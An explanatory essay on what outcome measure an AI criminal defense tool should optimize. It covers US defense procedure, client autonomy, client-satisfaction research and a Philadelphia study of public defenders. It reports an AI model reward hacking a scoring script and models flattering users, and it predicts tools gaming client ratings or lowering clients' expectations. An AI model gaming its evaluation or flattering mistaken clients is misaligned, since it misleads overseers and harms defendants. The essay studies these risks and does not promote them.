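# What outcome measure an AI criminal defense tool should optimize

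## How criminal cases are defended in the United States, and where AI is used

Criminal defense lawyers in the United States represent people whom the government accuses of crimes. They advise their clients, examine the prosecution's evidence, bargain with the prosecutor and, in the few cases that go to trial, argue before a judge or jury. In the last few years, they have started to use AI tools for parts of this work. Many of these tools run on large language models, which are programs that learn to read and write from huge amounts of text.

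Anyone who builds or buys an AI criminal defense tool has to choose an outcome measure. This is a recorded result, such as a conviction or the number of days in jail, used to score how well a defense did. Courts and jails already record many such results. A lawyer can strongly affect some of them but has very little influence on others, and the easiest way to see which is to follow a case.

### One felony case, from arrest to sentence

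In an invented but ordinary case, police stop a driver over a broken tail light, search his car and find a bag of pills. They arrest him for possessing drugs with intent to sell them. This is a felony, the more serious class of crime, which generally carries a possible sentence of more than a year in prison. Procedure varies by state, so what follows is the usual pattern.

The arrest produces the first record, before any defense lawyer starts work. Usually within a day or two, the driver appears before a judge, who decides whether he can go home while the case is open. The judge may release him on a promise to return, set bail (money he forfeits if he fails to come back), or order him held. If he is ordered held or cannot pay bail, he stays in jail. This is called pretrial detention, and the jail records every day of it. A lawyer who has had time to phone the man's employer and his sister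 can change the judge's mind, but in some counties no defense lawyer attends this hearing.

Next the prosecutor decides what to charge, which may differ from what the police wrote down. In federal court and some states, a grand jury, a panel of citizens who hear the prosecution's evidence in private, must approve a felony charge. Elsewhere a judge often holds a short hearing on whether the evidence is enough. The defense lawyer can try to persuade the prosecutor to reduce the charge or to agree to a treatment program that ends in dismissal, meaning the charge ends without a conviction. The court records the charges and any dismissal, but not the prosecutor's reasons for changing or dropping a charge.

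Next comes discovery, when the prosecution hands over its evidence: police reports, lab results, and now hours of video from officers' body cameras. The driver's case depends on the search. If the video shows that he never agreed to it and that the officers had no good reason to go ahead, his lawyer can ask the judge to exclude the pills, and without them the prosecution has little of a case. But the video can only help him if someone watches it. For *Neglected Discovery*, Turner et al. (2024) interviewed Texas defense attorneys, who knew that many of their peers fail to review the evidence in felony cases. The reasons they gave included the volume of digital material, weak technical skills, high caseloads, low pay, clients who want the case over with, and in some cases lack of diligence. A case that an unwatched video would have won can look the same in court records as one where the video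 showed nothing useful.

At some point during the case, the prosecutor makes a plea offer, which is a charge and a sentence in return for a guilty plea. Suppose the offer is simple possession with two years of probation. The client decides whether to accept, with the lawyer's advice. He weighs the offer against the chance of acquittal and the trial penalty, the extra punishment defendants receive when they are convicted at trial instead of pleading guilty. If he accepts, the court enters a conviction. Court data seldom include the first offer or any offers he rejected.

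Most convictions come from plea bargains. *The Sixth Amendment in the Age of Data*, a 2026 essay that proposes an AI system for public defenders, puts the share at over 95 percent. That figure is second-hand, and the essay elsewhere gives a range of 90 to 95 percent, so it is approximate. It is close to the figures the Supreme Court quoted in *Missouri v. Frye* in 2012, which were 97 percent of federal convictions and 94 percent of state ones. An outcome measure that looks only at trials would therefore ignore most of what defense lawyers do. According to the essay, lawyers also often give plea advice before anyone has fully reviewed the video, so they rely on the police summary instead.

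If the driver refuses the offer, he goes to trial, and a jury or judge convicts or acquits him. After a conviction or plea, the judge sets the sentence, unless the plea bargain has already fixed it. The lawyer still has work to do at sentencing. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (Cheong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a defender's account of a client who had grown up in a violent home. Evidence of that history allowed the judge to sentence one degree lower, in a range of three to five years instead of five to ten. The court records the sentence it announces. The jail or prison records how many days the person actually spends locked up, but usually nobody records whether he loses his job or apartment.

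### Three kinds of lawyer, and who pays them

The Sixth Amendment gives an accused person the right to a lawyer. For a long time, this mainly meant the right to bring a lawyer if you could pay for one. In 1963, the Supreme Court held in *Gideon v. Wainwright* that states must provide counsel to felony defendants too poor to hire their own. The Court did not specify how states should organize or fund this.

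Defendants who cannot afford a lawyer get one in two main ways. A public defender is a salaried lawyer in an office that represents these defendants. Appointed counsel is a private lawyer whom the court or county assigns and pays by the hour, by the case or under a contract. Many places use both, for instance when two people accused of the same crime need separate lawyers. A third kind of defense lawyer, retained counsel, is a private lawyer whom the defendant hires and pays.

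Each way of paying lawyers rewards something different. A salary is the same whether the lawyer watches the video or not. Hourly pay rewards time spent, up to any cap the county sets. A flat fee is a fixed payment per case, so every extra hour lowers the lawyer's earnings per hour. Chesa Boudin, a former San Francisco district attorney who now runs a criminal law center at Berkeley, described an extreme example in Marketplace's *Why are public defenders chronically overworked?* (2026). San Benito County in California had a flat-fee contract with a private firm. According to a report that Boudin cited, the firm spent less than five minutes with each client, filed no motions and took no cases to trial. This one example cannot show how much of this was due to the fee and how much to the firm, but the fee did give the firm a reason to spend less time on each case.

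Funding sources also vary by state. Some states run a single statewide defense office. California provides no ongoing state money for trial-level defense and leaves funding and standards to its counties. By Boudin's figures, those counties spend 56 cents on defense for every dollar they spend on prosecution.

All this affects who gets AI tools and who judges them. One public defender told Cheong and colleagues that every new technology has to go through county approval. A private lawyer who takes appointed cases could not afford a subscription to Westlaw, the standard commercial database of legal materials, let alone an AI product as well. The defendant is usually not the customer. A public defender's client chooses neither the lawyer nor the lawyer's software. An office or a county chooses the software, and it will judge it by the numbers it has.

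### What defenders use AI for at the end of 2026

In the Council on Criminal Justice's *Critical Case Studies* (2026), a task force examines the use of general-purpose AI for research, document review, drafting motions, analyzing discovery and preparing cases. The tools already in use cover much of that list, and evidence review is the most prominent use.

*Parity in Practice*, a white paper for the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (Clark, 2026), gives examples of AI tools for defenders. Kentucky's public defenders use JusticeText, which turns body-camera footage into searchable transcripts, and they report saving hours of review per case. A Wisconsin defender used the same product to find evidence of police misconduct, including detectives deliberately destroying evidence. Colorado's office has used Reduct to mark key clips, add captions and make court exhibits. The Los Angeles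 County public defender worked with Amazon on a system that extracts charges, maximum sentences and witnesses from scanned documents. It is meant to cut manual data entry by up to 85 percent.

The other large use of AI is legal search and drafting. New Jersey's statewide office has an AI search tool for its own past briefs. It also lets staff use language models for first drafts of memos, letters and policies, but they may not use that drafting tool for briefs or substantive legal research. Private practice seems to be less restrictive. 8am, a company that sells software to law firms, surveyed criminal law professionals for its 2026 industry report. Among those who already used AI, 63 percent used general-purpose tools for general research, 54 percent for brainstorming, 49 percent for summarizing documents and 46 percent for legal research. These percentages don't measure how common AI is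 among all defense lawyers.

Lawyers have reason to be cautious about drafting with AI, because language models sometimes invent cases or misstate real ones. By January 2026, according to a count that Clark cites, courts in at least 500 American cases had warned or punished someone for filing such material. Jenia Iontcheva Turner, a law professor at Southern Methodist University, surveyed prosecutors and defense attorneys and found that they use AI selectively, for tasks where they see little risk or where a person can check the output, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Turner on AI Discovery in Criminal Cases* (2026). Turner warns that a defense attorney who misses favorable evidence by deferring too much to a tool may be giving the client constitutionally ineffective assistance. Clark argues that failing to use AI can also amount to incompetent representation, since prosecutors have it.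 Both warnings can be right, and a lawyer with three hundred hours of video and no assistant could reasonably worry about both using AI and not using it.

People still make the decisions about the direction of a case. The best evidence on this comes from an experiment reported in *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms* (Abrams, Collopy and colleagues, 2026). Researchers gave public defenders software that predicts the sentence a client is likely to receive, which is important to know when weighing a plea offer. The defenders had said beforehand that they were keen to use it, and in tests it predicted sentences more accurately than they did. But they used it so little that the researchers could not measure any effect on sentencing. In interviews, some defenders said they distrusted a program that lacked information they had. Others had their routines and doubted that the benefit was worth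 changing them.

### The Princeton interviews

Cheong and colleagues at Princeton University give the fullest account of what defenders want from AI. For the first version of their study, they interviewed fourteen participants between March and August 2025. The later version covers seventeen people in fourteen interviews. Almost all were current or former public defenders. The researchers gave them realistic case files to reason through, then asked open-ended questions about their work and AI.

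Participants repeatedly said that legal research and writing were a fairly small part of their job, although the researchers had expected these to be the main use for AI and had prepared demonstrations of ChatGPT and Westlaw's AI product. When participants need a motion, they usually start from an old one that a colleague has shared. Reviewing evidence takes up much of their time, and sixteen of them were eager for help with it. They wanted transcripts, because people read faster than they can listen, and summaries to show which files deserve attention. Eight wanted a tool that finds a particular event in a long recording, such as an officer reading a suspect his rights.

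The researchers sorted defense work into five parts, and participants were less enthusiastic about using AI the closer the work came to the client and the courtroom. They found evidence review the most promising use. They saw a narrower role for AI in research and writing, always with a person checking its output. For client communication, they liked software that rewrites a legal letter at a sixth-grade reading level, but nearly all said that a machine could not take over the conversation. Courtroom work and defense strategy ranked last. As one participant said, "Clients have a right to counsel, not to machines." A lawyer arguing in court cannot stop to verify an output, and strategy depends on what the client wants and on knowing the local judges and prosecutors.

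The small, non-random sample limits how far these findings can be trusted. Five participants came from a single federal defender office, and six of the interviews were with law professors who used to be defenders. Most participants had little experience with the tools: 71 percent of the first fourteen had not used AI in their work, as had 59 percent of the larger group. Nine complained about the quality of AI output, but models have improved so much since the summer of 2025 that some of those complaints must be out of date. Other obstacles have nothing to do with model quality. For example, some prosecutors release sensitive evidence only if the defense agrees to keep it out of AI systems. The point about clients' wishes also holds regardless of how good the models are.

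Two of the researchers, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), have since argued in *Why Public Defense Should Incorporate AI Carefully* for adopting AI with care, but they reject automating public defense. They note that the dangers defenders fear come mostly from chatbots that generate text, and less from tools that search and sort existing material.

Defense lawyers now use AI mostly for tasks that come long before any result a court records. For example, a tool might find forty seconds of video, a lawyer might recognize its significance, and the prosecutor might improve the plea offer. Months later, a clerk records a conviction for a lesser charge. It is difficult to determine how much credit the tool deserves for that conviction. Assigning credit would become easier, and riskier, if tools began to advise on the plea itself. Defenders' reluctance in 2025 is weak evidence that this will not happen,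 because the models are changing fast and the lawyers are short of time.

### How a measure steers a tool

An outcome measure can act on a tool in three different ways, and they differ in how hard they push.

A developer can build the measure into training. The model produces many answers to the same problem, a program scores each one, and the training process makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This repeats many times, and no person looks at most of the answers. Real court results arrive months late and one at a time, so a developer would more likely train on predicted results. Software like the sentence predictor that Abrams and colleagues tested could supply the score. The model would learn to produce whatever lowers the predicted sentence, including answers that lower it only because the predictor is wrong.

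A developer can also use the measure to choose between versions of the tool, by running two candidates on the same set of old cases and releasing the one that scores higher. Doing this once does little harm, since there are only two candidates and neither was trained on the test. Repeating it fifty times begins to resemble training the tool on the test.

The figure a buyer uses to decide whether to renew the contract also influences the vendor, who learns what the office counts and improves that by whatever means are cheapest. The benefits Clark reports from Kentucky and Los Angeles are largely time savings, which is understandable because an office can see them within weeks. But a vendor can also save a lawyer's time by writing summaries so smooth that the lawyer stops opening the recordings, which would look like success when the office decides whether to renew.

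The measure in each of these uses is a proxy for something hard to observe. Nobody can directly observe whether a client got the best defense available, so people count convictions, months, or hours. A proxy that describes past results well can stop tracking what it stood for once people use it as a target. This is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975.

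METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published several clear examples involving language models in June 2025 in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. In one, METR asked o3, a model from OpenAI, to write a fast version of a small program. A scoring script would check the program's answer and time it. o3 submitted code that searched the running script for the correct answer, which the script had already computed for its check, and returned that answer. The code also interfered with the timing. The script therefore scored o3's program as extremely fast, even though o3 had not done the task.

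METR could catch this because it could read the code and the task had a right answer. An evaluator has much less information in a criminal case. If a tool advises the driver to take the probation offer and he takes it, the records will show a conviction, a short case and no prison time. Nobody will find out whether the video would have got the charge dismissed unless a person goes back and watches it.

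## What a defense is meant to achieve, and what clients want

Suppose someone does go back and watch the video, and it shows that the search was illegal. The driver's lawyer may still have done the job properly. Perhaps the lawyer had watched it too and told the driver he had a fair chance of winning, and the driver took the probation anyway because he could not face months more of court dates. If so, the lawyer served him well, because he knew his chances and made his own choice.

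### Who decides the goal

Each U.S. state adopts its own rules of conduct for lawyers, mostly based on a model written by the American Bar Association (ABA). Under Rule 1.2(a) of the model, a lawyer must follow the client's decisions about the objectives of the case and must consult the client about the means. In a criminal case the client decides, after consulting the lawyer, what plea to enter, whether to give up a jury trial and whether to testify. The ABA's *Variations of the ABA Model Rules of Professional Conduct* (2021) shows that many states copy this rule word for word, while Alaska adds the decision whether to appeal and Kansas specifies that the lawyer chooses the means. The comment to Minnesota's version, which the Minnesota Legislature publishes, gives the client "ultimate authority" over the purposes of the representation, within the limits of the law and the lawyer's professional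 obligations.

The Supreme Court decided how far this authority goes in *McCoy v. Louisiana* (2018). Louisiana had charged Robert McCoy with murdering his estranged wife's mother, stepfather and son. McCoy insisted that he had been out of state and that corrupt police had killed them. His lawyer, Larry English, did not believe him, given the prosecution's evidence. English thought he could best save McCoy's life by admitting the killings, arguing that McCoy's mental state ruled out first-degree murder, and asking the jury for mercy. McCoy objected in private and in open court. English still told the jury that his client was the killer, and the jury returned three death verdicts.

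The Court voted six to three to order a new trial. It held that a lawyer may not admit a client's guilt over the client's objection, even when the lawyer believes from experience that doing so is the best chance of avoiding execution. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote for the majority that a client might not share the lawyer's aim. He may want above all to escape the disgrace of admitting that he killed members of his family, or he may think life in prison not worth living and prefer to risk death for any hope of exoneration.

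A defendant who complains about a lawyer's mistake ordinarily has to show that it harmed the result. McCoy did not, because the Court considered the violation complete once English took over a decision that belonged to his client. McCoy was therefore entitled to a new trial even if his alibi had no chance of persuading the jury. Counting convictions, years in prison or death sentences could not have revealed this violation.

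Lawyers still run the trial, and they have more discretion when a client expresses no wish. In the earlier *Florida v. Nixon*, which the Court left standing, the lawyer had conceded guilt for a client who was mostly unresponsive and neither approved nor protested. Much of what AI tools do now is useful whatever the client's aim. If a tool searches a recording for an officer's request to search a car, a developer can score it on whether it finds the request. The problem arises when a tool recommends one course over another, because a recommendation depends on a goal. Rule 1.2(a) binds lawyers, so a software company does not break it by building in a single goal for every client. But a lawyer who relies on that software could give advice that serves a goal the client never chose.

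### Two clients with the same offer

Two hypothetical men in the driver's position are in jail because they cannot pay bail. They face the same charge on the same evidence, and the prosecutor has made them the same offer, which is to plead guilty to simple possession, accept two years of probation and go home today. Their lawyers both estimate that a client who refuses will wait about 120 days in jail for the judge to rule on the search, with a 40 percent chance of winning, which would end the case. If he loses, he can expect a conviction and another year in jail. The numbers are invented, but lawyers regularly have to make such estimates.

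The first man is an American citizen who will lose his job if he misses another shift. He takes the offer. Refusing it would mean 120 days for certain and a 60 percent chance of 365 more, or 339 days on average.

The second man has a green card and two young children. A drug conviction would make him deportable, and his lawyer has a duty to warn him of that. Refusing gives him a 40 percent chance of staying in the country in exchange for the same 339 days. Dividing 339 by 0.4 gives about 850, so refusing is the better choice if he would rather spend 850 days in jail than be deported. Many parents would accept much more jail time than that to avoid deportation.

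A tool that minimized expected days in jail would advise both men to accept, and one that minimized convictions would advise both to refuse, so either tool would give one of them bad advice. Predicting the judge more accurately would not help, because the predictions for the two men are already identical, and the tool needs information about what each man cares about.

The Supreme Court has accepted reasoning like the second man's. In *Lee v. United States* (2017), an immigrant from South Korea pleaded guilty to a drug charge after his lawyer wrongly assured him that he would not be deported. Although he had almost no defense to offer at trial, the Court ruled for him because a person in his position could rationally prefer a very small chance of acquittal to near-certain deportation.

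Even if most clients want no conviction, no jail and a quick end to the case, a plea offer usually makes them give up one of these to get another. The prosecutor offers a lighter punishment in return for a certain conviction, and most convictions involve that choice. A tool could use these shared goals as its default, without asking the client, when one option is better in every respect. In other cases the lawyer can override the default, but lawyers with too many cases may not get around to it.

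Another option is to ask each client for a goal at the start and score the tool on whether he achieves it. This is closer to what the law requires, but the tool could influence the goal, because clients often settle on one while talking to their lawyer and a tool could take part in that conversation. If it persuades a frightened client that five years would be a good result, a four-year sentence counts as a success. The score would reward a tool for lowering a client's expectations as well as for winning a motion, and lowering expectations is much easier. Researchers have not observed a tool doing this, so it remains a prediction.

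### The constitutional minimum

Courts decide whether a defense was good enough using the test from *Strickland v. Washington* (1984). A defendant who claims that his lawyer was constitutionally ineffective must show that the lawyer's work was deficient, meaning it fell below an objective standard of reasonableness. He must also show prejudice, a reasonable probability that the result would have been different without the lawyer's errors. Judges strongly presume that the lawyer acted reasonably.

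The facts of the case show how low this bar is. David Washington had pleaded guilty to three murders in Florida and faced a hearing on whether he would be executed. His lawyer spoke to his wife and mother by telephone but never met them, looked for no other character witnesses, and did not ask for a psychiatric examination. The Supreme Court held that this was reasonable and that the missing evidence would not have changed the sentence. It said the purpose of the constitutional guarantee was to ensure a fair trial, and that improving the quality of legal representation was a separate goal.

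If a developer scored a tool on whether its work would pass *Strickland*, a lot of bad work would score well. A lawyer who never opened the driver's video would usually pass, because the defendant can't prove prejudice from a recording nobody has watched. Courts also apply the test only when a convicted person brings a claim, often years later and without a lawyer.

A score that gives nearly every defense the same mark is also useless for choosing between two versions of a tool, and a model trained on it would have almost nothing to learn from. *Strickland* does make sense as a floor, because nobody should use a tool whose advice would fail even this test.

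### What clients say they want

Few researchers have asked clients what they want from a defense lawyer, and most of their samples were small. Sandys and Pruss (2017), in *Correlates of Satisfaction Among Clients of a Public Defender Agency*, questioned 120 clients of one rural agency. The clients were generally satisfied, and their satisfaction correlated with signs that the lawyer communicated, investigated and advocated for them. Clients of the same agency, describing what they wanted in their own words, similarly said they wanted honesty, regular contact and an investigation guided by their own account of events.

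Davidson, Ostrom and Kleiman (2022) interviewed 36 public defense clients in Minnesota. Sixteen had traditional public defenders, and twenty had holistic defense, in which a team of lawyers, social workers and other staff also helps with problems outside the criminal case. Distrust and cynicism were widespread in both groups, but the researchers concluded that holistic defense gave lawyers practical ways to build trust. The interviews can suggest why clients trust a lawyer, but there were too few to measure how much difference the holistic model makes.

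*Centering Clients in Public Defense Research* (Foxen, 2025) reports what eleven participants said at a two-hour listening session held by the National Legal Aid & Defender Association in January 2024. Most were experienced advocates for reform, so they may not be typical clients. They began by speaking up for public defenders, whom they saw as overloaded and outmatched by prosecutors. They complained about pressure to plead guilty, lawyers who did not listen, and plea bargains whose lifelong consequences nobody had explained. One woman, arrested at 13, said that her lawyer talked her into a plea bargain and that she did not know her parents had said no to it.

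Another participant said that when a lawyer asks a client whether he understands, the client is embarrassed to say no, so he says yes and goes back to his unit still confused. A tool that ends its explanation by asking "Does that make sense?" will get a lot of false yeses for the same reason.

The largest of these surveys, reported in the Oregon Public Defense Services Commission's *Strategic Insights Report*, gathered 754 responses. It asked clients to name one thing their lawyer should improve, and 593 answered. Better communication came first, with 19 percent. Another 14 percent said the lawyer was already doing a great job, and only 1 percent said "get me out of jail." That low figure doesn't show that clients are indifferent to being in jail, because the question was about the lawyer, and some clients may think their release is out of the lawyer's hands.

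Almost none of what these clients asked for appears in court records. An AI tool could answer questions at any hour and explain a plea in plain language, but because the clients were talking about human lawyers, these studies cannot show whether people using such a tool would feel listened to.

### Client satisfaction as an outcome measure

Since the client sets the goal, an obvious outcome measure is how satisfied he is afterwards. Some of the most detailed evidence on such ratings is almost fifty years old. For *Criminal Courts* (1978), Casper's team interviewed a random sample of men charged with felonies in Phoenix, Baltimore and Detroit, 812 early in their cases and 628 of them again at the end. Casper combined nine questions about the lawyer into one scale and split it near the middle, so a "high" rating means roughly the upper half.

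Clients' ratings of their lawyers varied a lot with the result. Among clients with state-paid lawyers, 72 percent of those whose charges were dismissed rated the lawyer high, compared with 36 percent of those who pleaded guilty and got probation and 25 percent of those who pleaded guilty and went to jail or prison. A lawyer's rating can therefore benefit from events the lawyer didn't control, such as a prosecutor dropping a case because a witness moved away.

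Clients also rated their lawyers higher after a trial than after a plea. Of the 45 men who were convicted at trial and locked up, 38 percent gave a high rating, about the same share as among those who pleaded guilty and got probation. Casper attributed this to clients seeing their lawyers fight for them at trial, whereas plea bargaining mostly happens out of their sight. The trial group is small, so the exact figure is uncertain. But if the pattern holds, a tool that optimized for client ratings could learn to recommend trials to people who would be better off taking the plea.

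Clients also gave more high ratings to state-paid lawyers who spent more time with them, from 34 percent for less than ten minutes to 67 percent for more than three hours. In Casper's data, however, time with the lawyer was unrelated to the sentence. Unlike a lawyer, whose hours are limited, a chatbot can talk to a client for hours at almost no cost. If clients respond to it as they do to lawyers, it could earn high ratings without improving anybody's case.

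One of Casper's findings suggests that ratings reflect more than the result. He had asked the men early on what they thought of public defenders in general. When he took those answers into account, the sentence no longer predicted how convicted clients rated their own public defender, but time, having a trial and the client's earlier opinion still did. This somewhat strengthens the case for ratings, but it also means that a rating partly measures what the client believed before he had much experience of the lawyer.

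*Procedural Justice in Felony Cases* (Casper, Tyler and Fisher, 1988) later reanalyzed the 411 convicted defendants from this sample and found that those who thought the process was fair were more satisfied, even after accounting for their sentences. It is hard to be sure that the sense of fairness came first, since a defendant angry about his sentence may decide afterwards that the process was unfair.

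Who answers a client survey can also skew its results. In Oregon, defense providers helped advertise and distribute the survey, so a lawyer who expected a bad review could choose not to mention it. The commission also wanted to distribute it more widely through the prison system but could not get through the review process in time, which probably left out many of the people with the worst results. Even with a professional survey team, Casper lost 184 of his 812 men between the two interviews.

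It also matters when clients are asked. Sandys and Pruss sensibly tried to question them both early in the case and after it ended. An early rating cannot reflect the result, and a late one may reflect little else. Even a rating given after the case ends can miss later consequences, such as a landlord turning the client down because of the conviction.

Average ratings can also mislead. On a scale from 1 to 5, Oregon clients gave an average of 3.01 to the statement that their attorney did a good job. Answers throughout the survey clustered at the two extremes, so an average near the middle doesn't mean that most clients were lukewarm. A vendor whose contract depended on that average could raise it by helping dissatisfied clients or by surveying fewer of them.

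Finally, clients often cannot tell whether the legal work was good, since they have no way of rating a motion that their lawyer never thought to file. The commission reported that many clients were unsure what their lawyer could improve (one suggested that his attorney shave his beard) or judged the lawyer by the outcome of the case.

### Flattery

Language models are known to flatter people and agree with them even when they are wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. Many suspect that it comes from a common stage of training in which people compare pairs of answers and the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. If people prefer answers that agree with them, the model learns to agree.

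OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because the update had made the model excessively flattering. The company later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought that this and other changes had weakened the signal that had limited flattery. A legal tool that learned from client ratings would use a similar signal.

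*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier research with similar findings. In one set of human preference data, agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answers people preferred. People sometimes chose a well-written flattering answer over a correct one. Another group of researchers compared eleven models with human advisers and found that the models protected the user's self-image 45 percentage points more on average. In 48 percent of cases, the models agreed with whichever side of a moral conflict the user took.

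But newer work suggests that approval is only part of the cause of sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that, across three sets of preference data, people on average somewhat preferred validating answers, though ties were common and the preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) presents evidence that preference training plays only a secondary role in sycophancy. If that is right, leaving client ratings out of training would not be enough to eliminate flattery, though including them could still make it worse when the client is mistaken.

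Criminal defendants are often mistaken about important things. One may be sure that any jury will see he is innocent and be about to refuse the best offer he will get. Another is so desperate to get home that he wants to plead guilty before anyone has watched the video evidence. A flattering tool would encourage both, and both might rate it highly right afterward. A good lawyer would argue with them first and then respect their decision. Lee, Jaynes and Ropp (2021), in *Satisfaction, Legitimacy, and Guilty Pleas*, found that a lawyer's influence on plea decisions depends on how satisfied the defendant is with the lawyer. If the same holds for software, flattery could also change how much weight clients give to a tool's advice.

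### What only the client can report

Still, there is a strong argument for asking clients. Conversations between lawyers and clients are confidential, and court records seldom show whether the lawyer returned calls, explained the offer or listened to the client's story, so the client is often the only other person who knows. Casper also rejected the idea that lawyers must choose between satisfying clients and defending them well. A client who distrusts his lawyer may hold back facts the defense needs. Sandys and Pruss discuss using their satisfaction measure to help lawyers improve and as one indicator of quality. McCoy would presumably have given his lawyer a terrible rating, and that rating would have reflected a real violation.

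The most useful questions are probably specific ones. A client asked "Were you satisfied?" may rate the result, his mood and the lawyer's manner all at once, whereas "Did anyone tell you about the offer before it expired?" has a factual answer. Foxen's participants wanted a way to make sure clients fully understand the lifelong effects of a plea. A tool could help by asking the client to explain in his own words what will happen to his job or green card if he pleads guilty, which he can't answer with a polite yes. A vendor could inflate the results by having the tool coach clients on the answers, but a client who has learned the right answer at least knows what the plea will do to him.

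## Public defenders and appointed lawyers compared

A client can report whether his lawyer explained a plea offer, but he can't know how his case would have ended with a different lawyer. Researchers can estimate this for groups of clients by comparing lawyers who handle similar cases. Many have compared public defenders with appointed counsel, and several recorded more than one result for the same clients, which helps in choosing an outcome measure. If one type of lawyer's clients spend much less time in prison but are convicted about as often, a tool scored on convictions would learn little from what those lawyers do well.

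### Why raw comparisons mislead

The simplest way to compare public defenders with appointed lawyers is to average the results in court records for each group. The main weakness of this method is case mix, meaning differences in the seriousness of the charges, the evidence and the clients' criminal records. A lawyer who defends people accused of robbery will see more clients go to prison than an equally good lawyer who defends people accused of shoplifting.

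San Francisco's public defender's office takes most cases in which the defendant cannot pay, and many of these are misdemeanors. When the office has a conflict of interest, such as having once represented a witness, the case goes to a private lawyer from a list. Serious cases produce more conflicts, so appointed lawyers' cases are more serious on average. Shem-Tov's *Make or Buy?* (2022) used the city's court records from 2006 to 2016 to measure how much this skews comparisons between the two. Across all cases, people who started with a public defender got prison terms about 33 percent shorter than people who started with an appointed lawyer. The gap fell to about 18 percent after he adjusted for charges, criminal record and demographics, and to about 10 percent when he compared only people arrested in the same incident.

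Case mix may not explain all of that shrinkage, because the last figure comes only from cases with several defendants, where the choice of lawyer could matter less. The percentages are also approximate, because most defendants got no prison time and Shem-Tov had to transform the numbers to handle so many zeros. Still, a county that relied on the raw figure could believe its defenders' advantage was three times what it is.

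Another problem is that some clients choose their lawyers. A defendant who knows the evidence against him is weak has good reason to borrow from his family and hire a lawyer. If many defendants do this, retained lawyers get cases that are easier to win and public defenders keep the rest.

Researchers can adjust for recorded differences, such as charges and prior convictions, but court databases do not list whether the eyewitness was drunk or whether the defendant has an alibi. Random assignment, which gives cases to lawyers by chance or rotation, helps with these unrecorded differences too. If chance decides who gets which lawyer, the clients of public defenders and appointed lawyers start out alike on average, even in ways nobody recorded. With enough cases, a difference in their results must come from what happened after the assignment.

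### One murder defendant in five

Philadelphia has assigned murder cases this way. The city's public defender had long represented nearly everyone who could not afford a lawyer, except people accused of murder, whose cases went to private lawyers. Starting in April 1993, a court clerk kept a log of murder defendants and assigned every fifth one to the public defender, while judges appointed private lawyers for the other four.

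*How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (Anderson and Heaton, 2012) followed 3,157 of these defendants, charged between 1994 and 2005. The clerk had assigned 480 of them, or 15 percent, to the public defender. The share was below 20 percent partly because the clerk skipped the office's turn when it already represented someone else in the same case. The two groups looked much alike at the start. The average age was about 26 in both, and the public defender's group had slightly more prior charges. Across 29 characteristics, the differences were no larger than chance would often produce.

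The results by initial assignment, before any correction, were as follows.

| Result | Assigned to appointed counsel | Assigned to the public defender |
|---|---|---|
| Convicted of any charge | 80.1% | 79.2% |
| Convicted of murder | 56.5% | 54.3% |
| Pleaded guilty | 28.1% | 38.4% |
| Life sentence | 26.2% | 19.5% |
| Expected time served | 10.97 years | 9.81 years |

Many of these defendants were still in prison, so Anderson and Heaton had to estimate the time they would serve. They used national records of 15,721 people released after a murder sentence to find how long prisoners of similar age with similar sentences had served. Those sentenced to 30 years in their early twenties, for example, had served about 16 on average. The estimates are probably too low because newer laws keep prisoners in for longer, but there is no obvious reason why this error would differ between the two kinds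 of lawyer.

About four in five defendants in each group were convicted of something, but the public defender's group had a quarter fewer life sentences and would spend more than a year less in prison on average. An evaluator who looked only at the conviction rates in the first row would conclude that the kind of lawyer made no difference.

The public defender would have ranked well below the appointed lawyers if lawyers had been scored on how often they avoided a guilty plea. Anderson and Heaton suggest that the defenders were better at persuading clients to plead guilty to lesser charges, sparing those clients a murder conviction and a life sentence. The appointed lawyers' clients went to trial more often and gave up the discount for pleading guilty, but were convicted of something just as often. Because pleas and trials weren't assigned at random, the data can't show whether the defenders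 negotiated better, argued better at trial or were better at judging which cases to try.

### Correcting for clients who changed lawyers

The figures in the table understate the difference between the lawyers because many defendants did not keep their first type of lawyer. Some families raised the money to hire one. The public defender also had to give up cases when it discovered a conflict of interest, and it replaced them with cases from the appointed lawyers' share. By the formal arraignment, an early court hearing on the charges, only 59.2 percent of defendants assigned to the public defender still had one, while 15.5 percent of those assigned to appointed counsel had a public defender instead.

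Comparing people by the lawyer they actually had, rather than the one they were originally assigned, would bring back the problem that random assignment was meant to solve. For example, a murder with many witnesses is more likely to involve someone the public defender once represented, so the office may have to give up its more complicated cases. When Anderson and Heaton compared people by actual lawyer, with the usual statistical adjustments, the public defender's advantage in time served shrank to 0.68 years, and murder convictions appeared slightly more common among the defender's clients.

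Their solution is to keep the groups as the clerk created them and then scale up the difference. Take 100 people assigned to the public defender and 100 assigned to appointed counsel. About 59 of the first hundred had a public defender at arraignment and about 16 of the other hundred did, so the assignment changed the kind of lawyer for roughly 44 people in every 100. The exact gap is 43.7 percentage points. The average difference in expected time served was 1.16 years per person, or 116 years per hundred people. If the assignment mattered only because of the lawyer a person ended up with, those 116 years all belong to the 43.7 people whose lawyer it changed:

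1.16 ÷ 0.437 ≈ 2.65 years each

That is about 24 percent of the 10.97 years expected in the appointed group. Anderson and Heaton, who also adjust for charges, criminal record and other characteristics, estimate 2.61 years. Dividing the 6.7-percentage-point gap in life sentences the same way gives a gap of about 15 points.

The correction assumes that the original assignment had no other effect. That assumption would fail if a public defender did useful work in the first weeks and then had to leave the case. Some people whom the calculation treats as unaffected would then have benefited, and the 2.65-year estimate would be too high. The division also magnifies chance variation along with the effect, and the plausible range around the adjusted estimate runs from roughly one year to more than four.

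After these adjustments, having a public defender cut the chance of a life sentence by 62 percent and of a murder conviction by 19 percent. The evidence is much stronger for life sentences. The fall in murder convictions is statistically significant only when the researchers adjust for case characteristics, and it loses significance when they correct for the number of outcomes tested. They could draw no conclusion about death sentences because only 1.3 percent of defendants received one.

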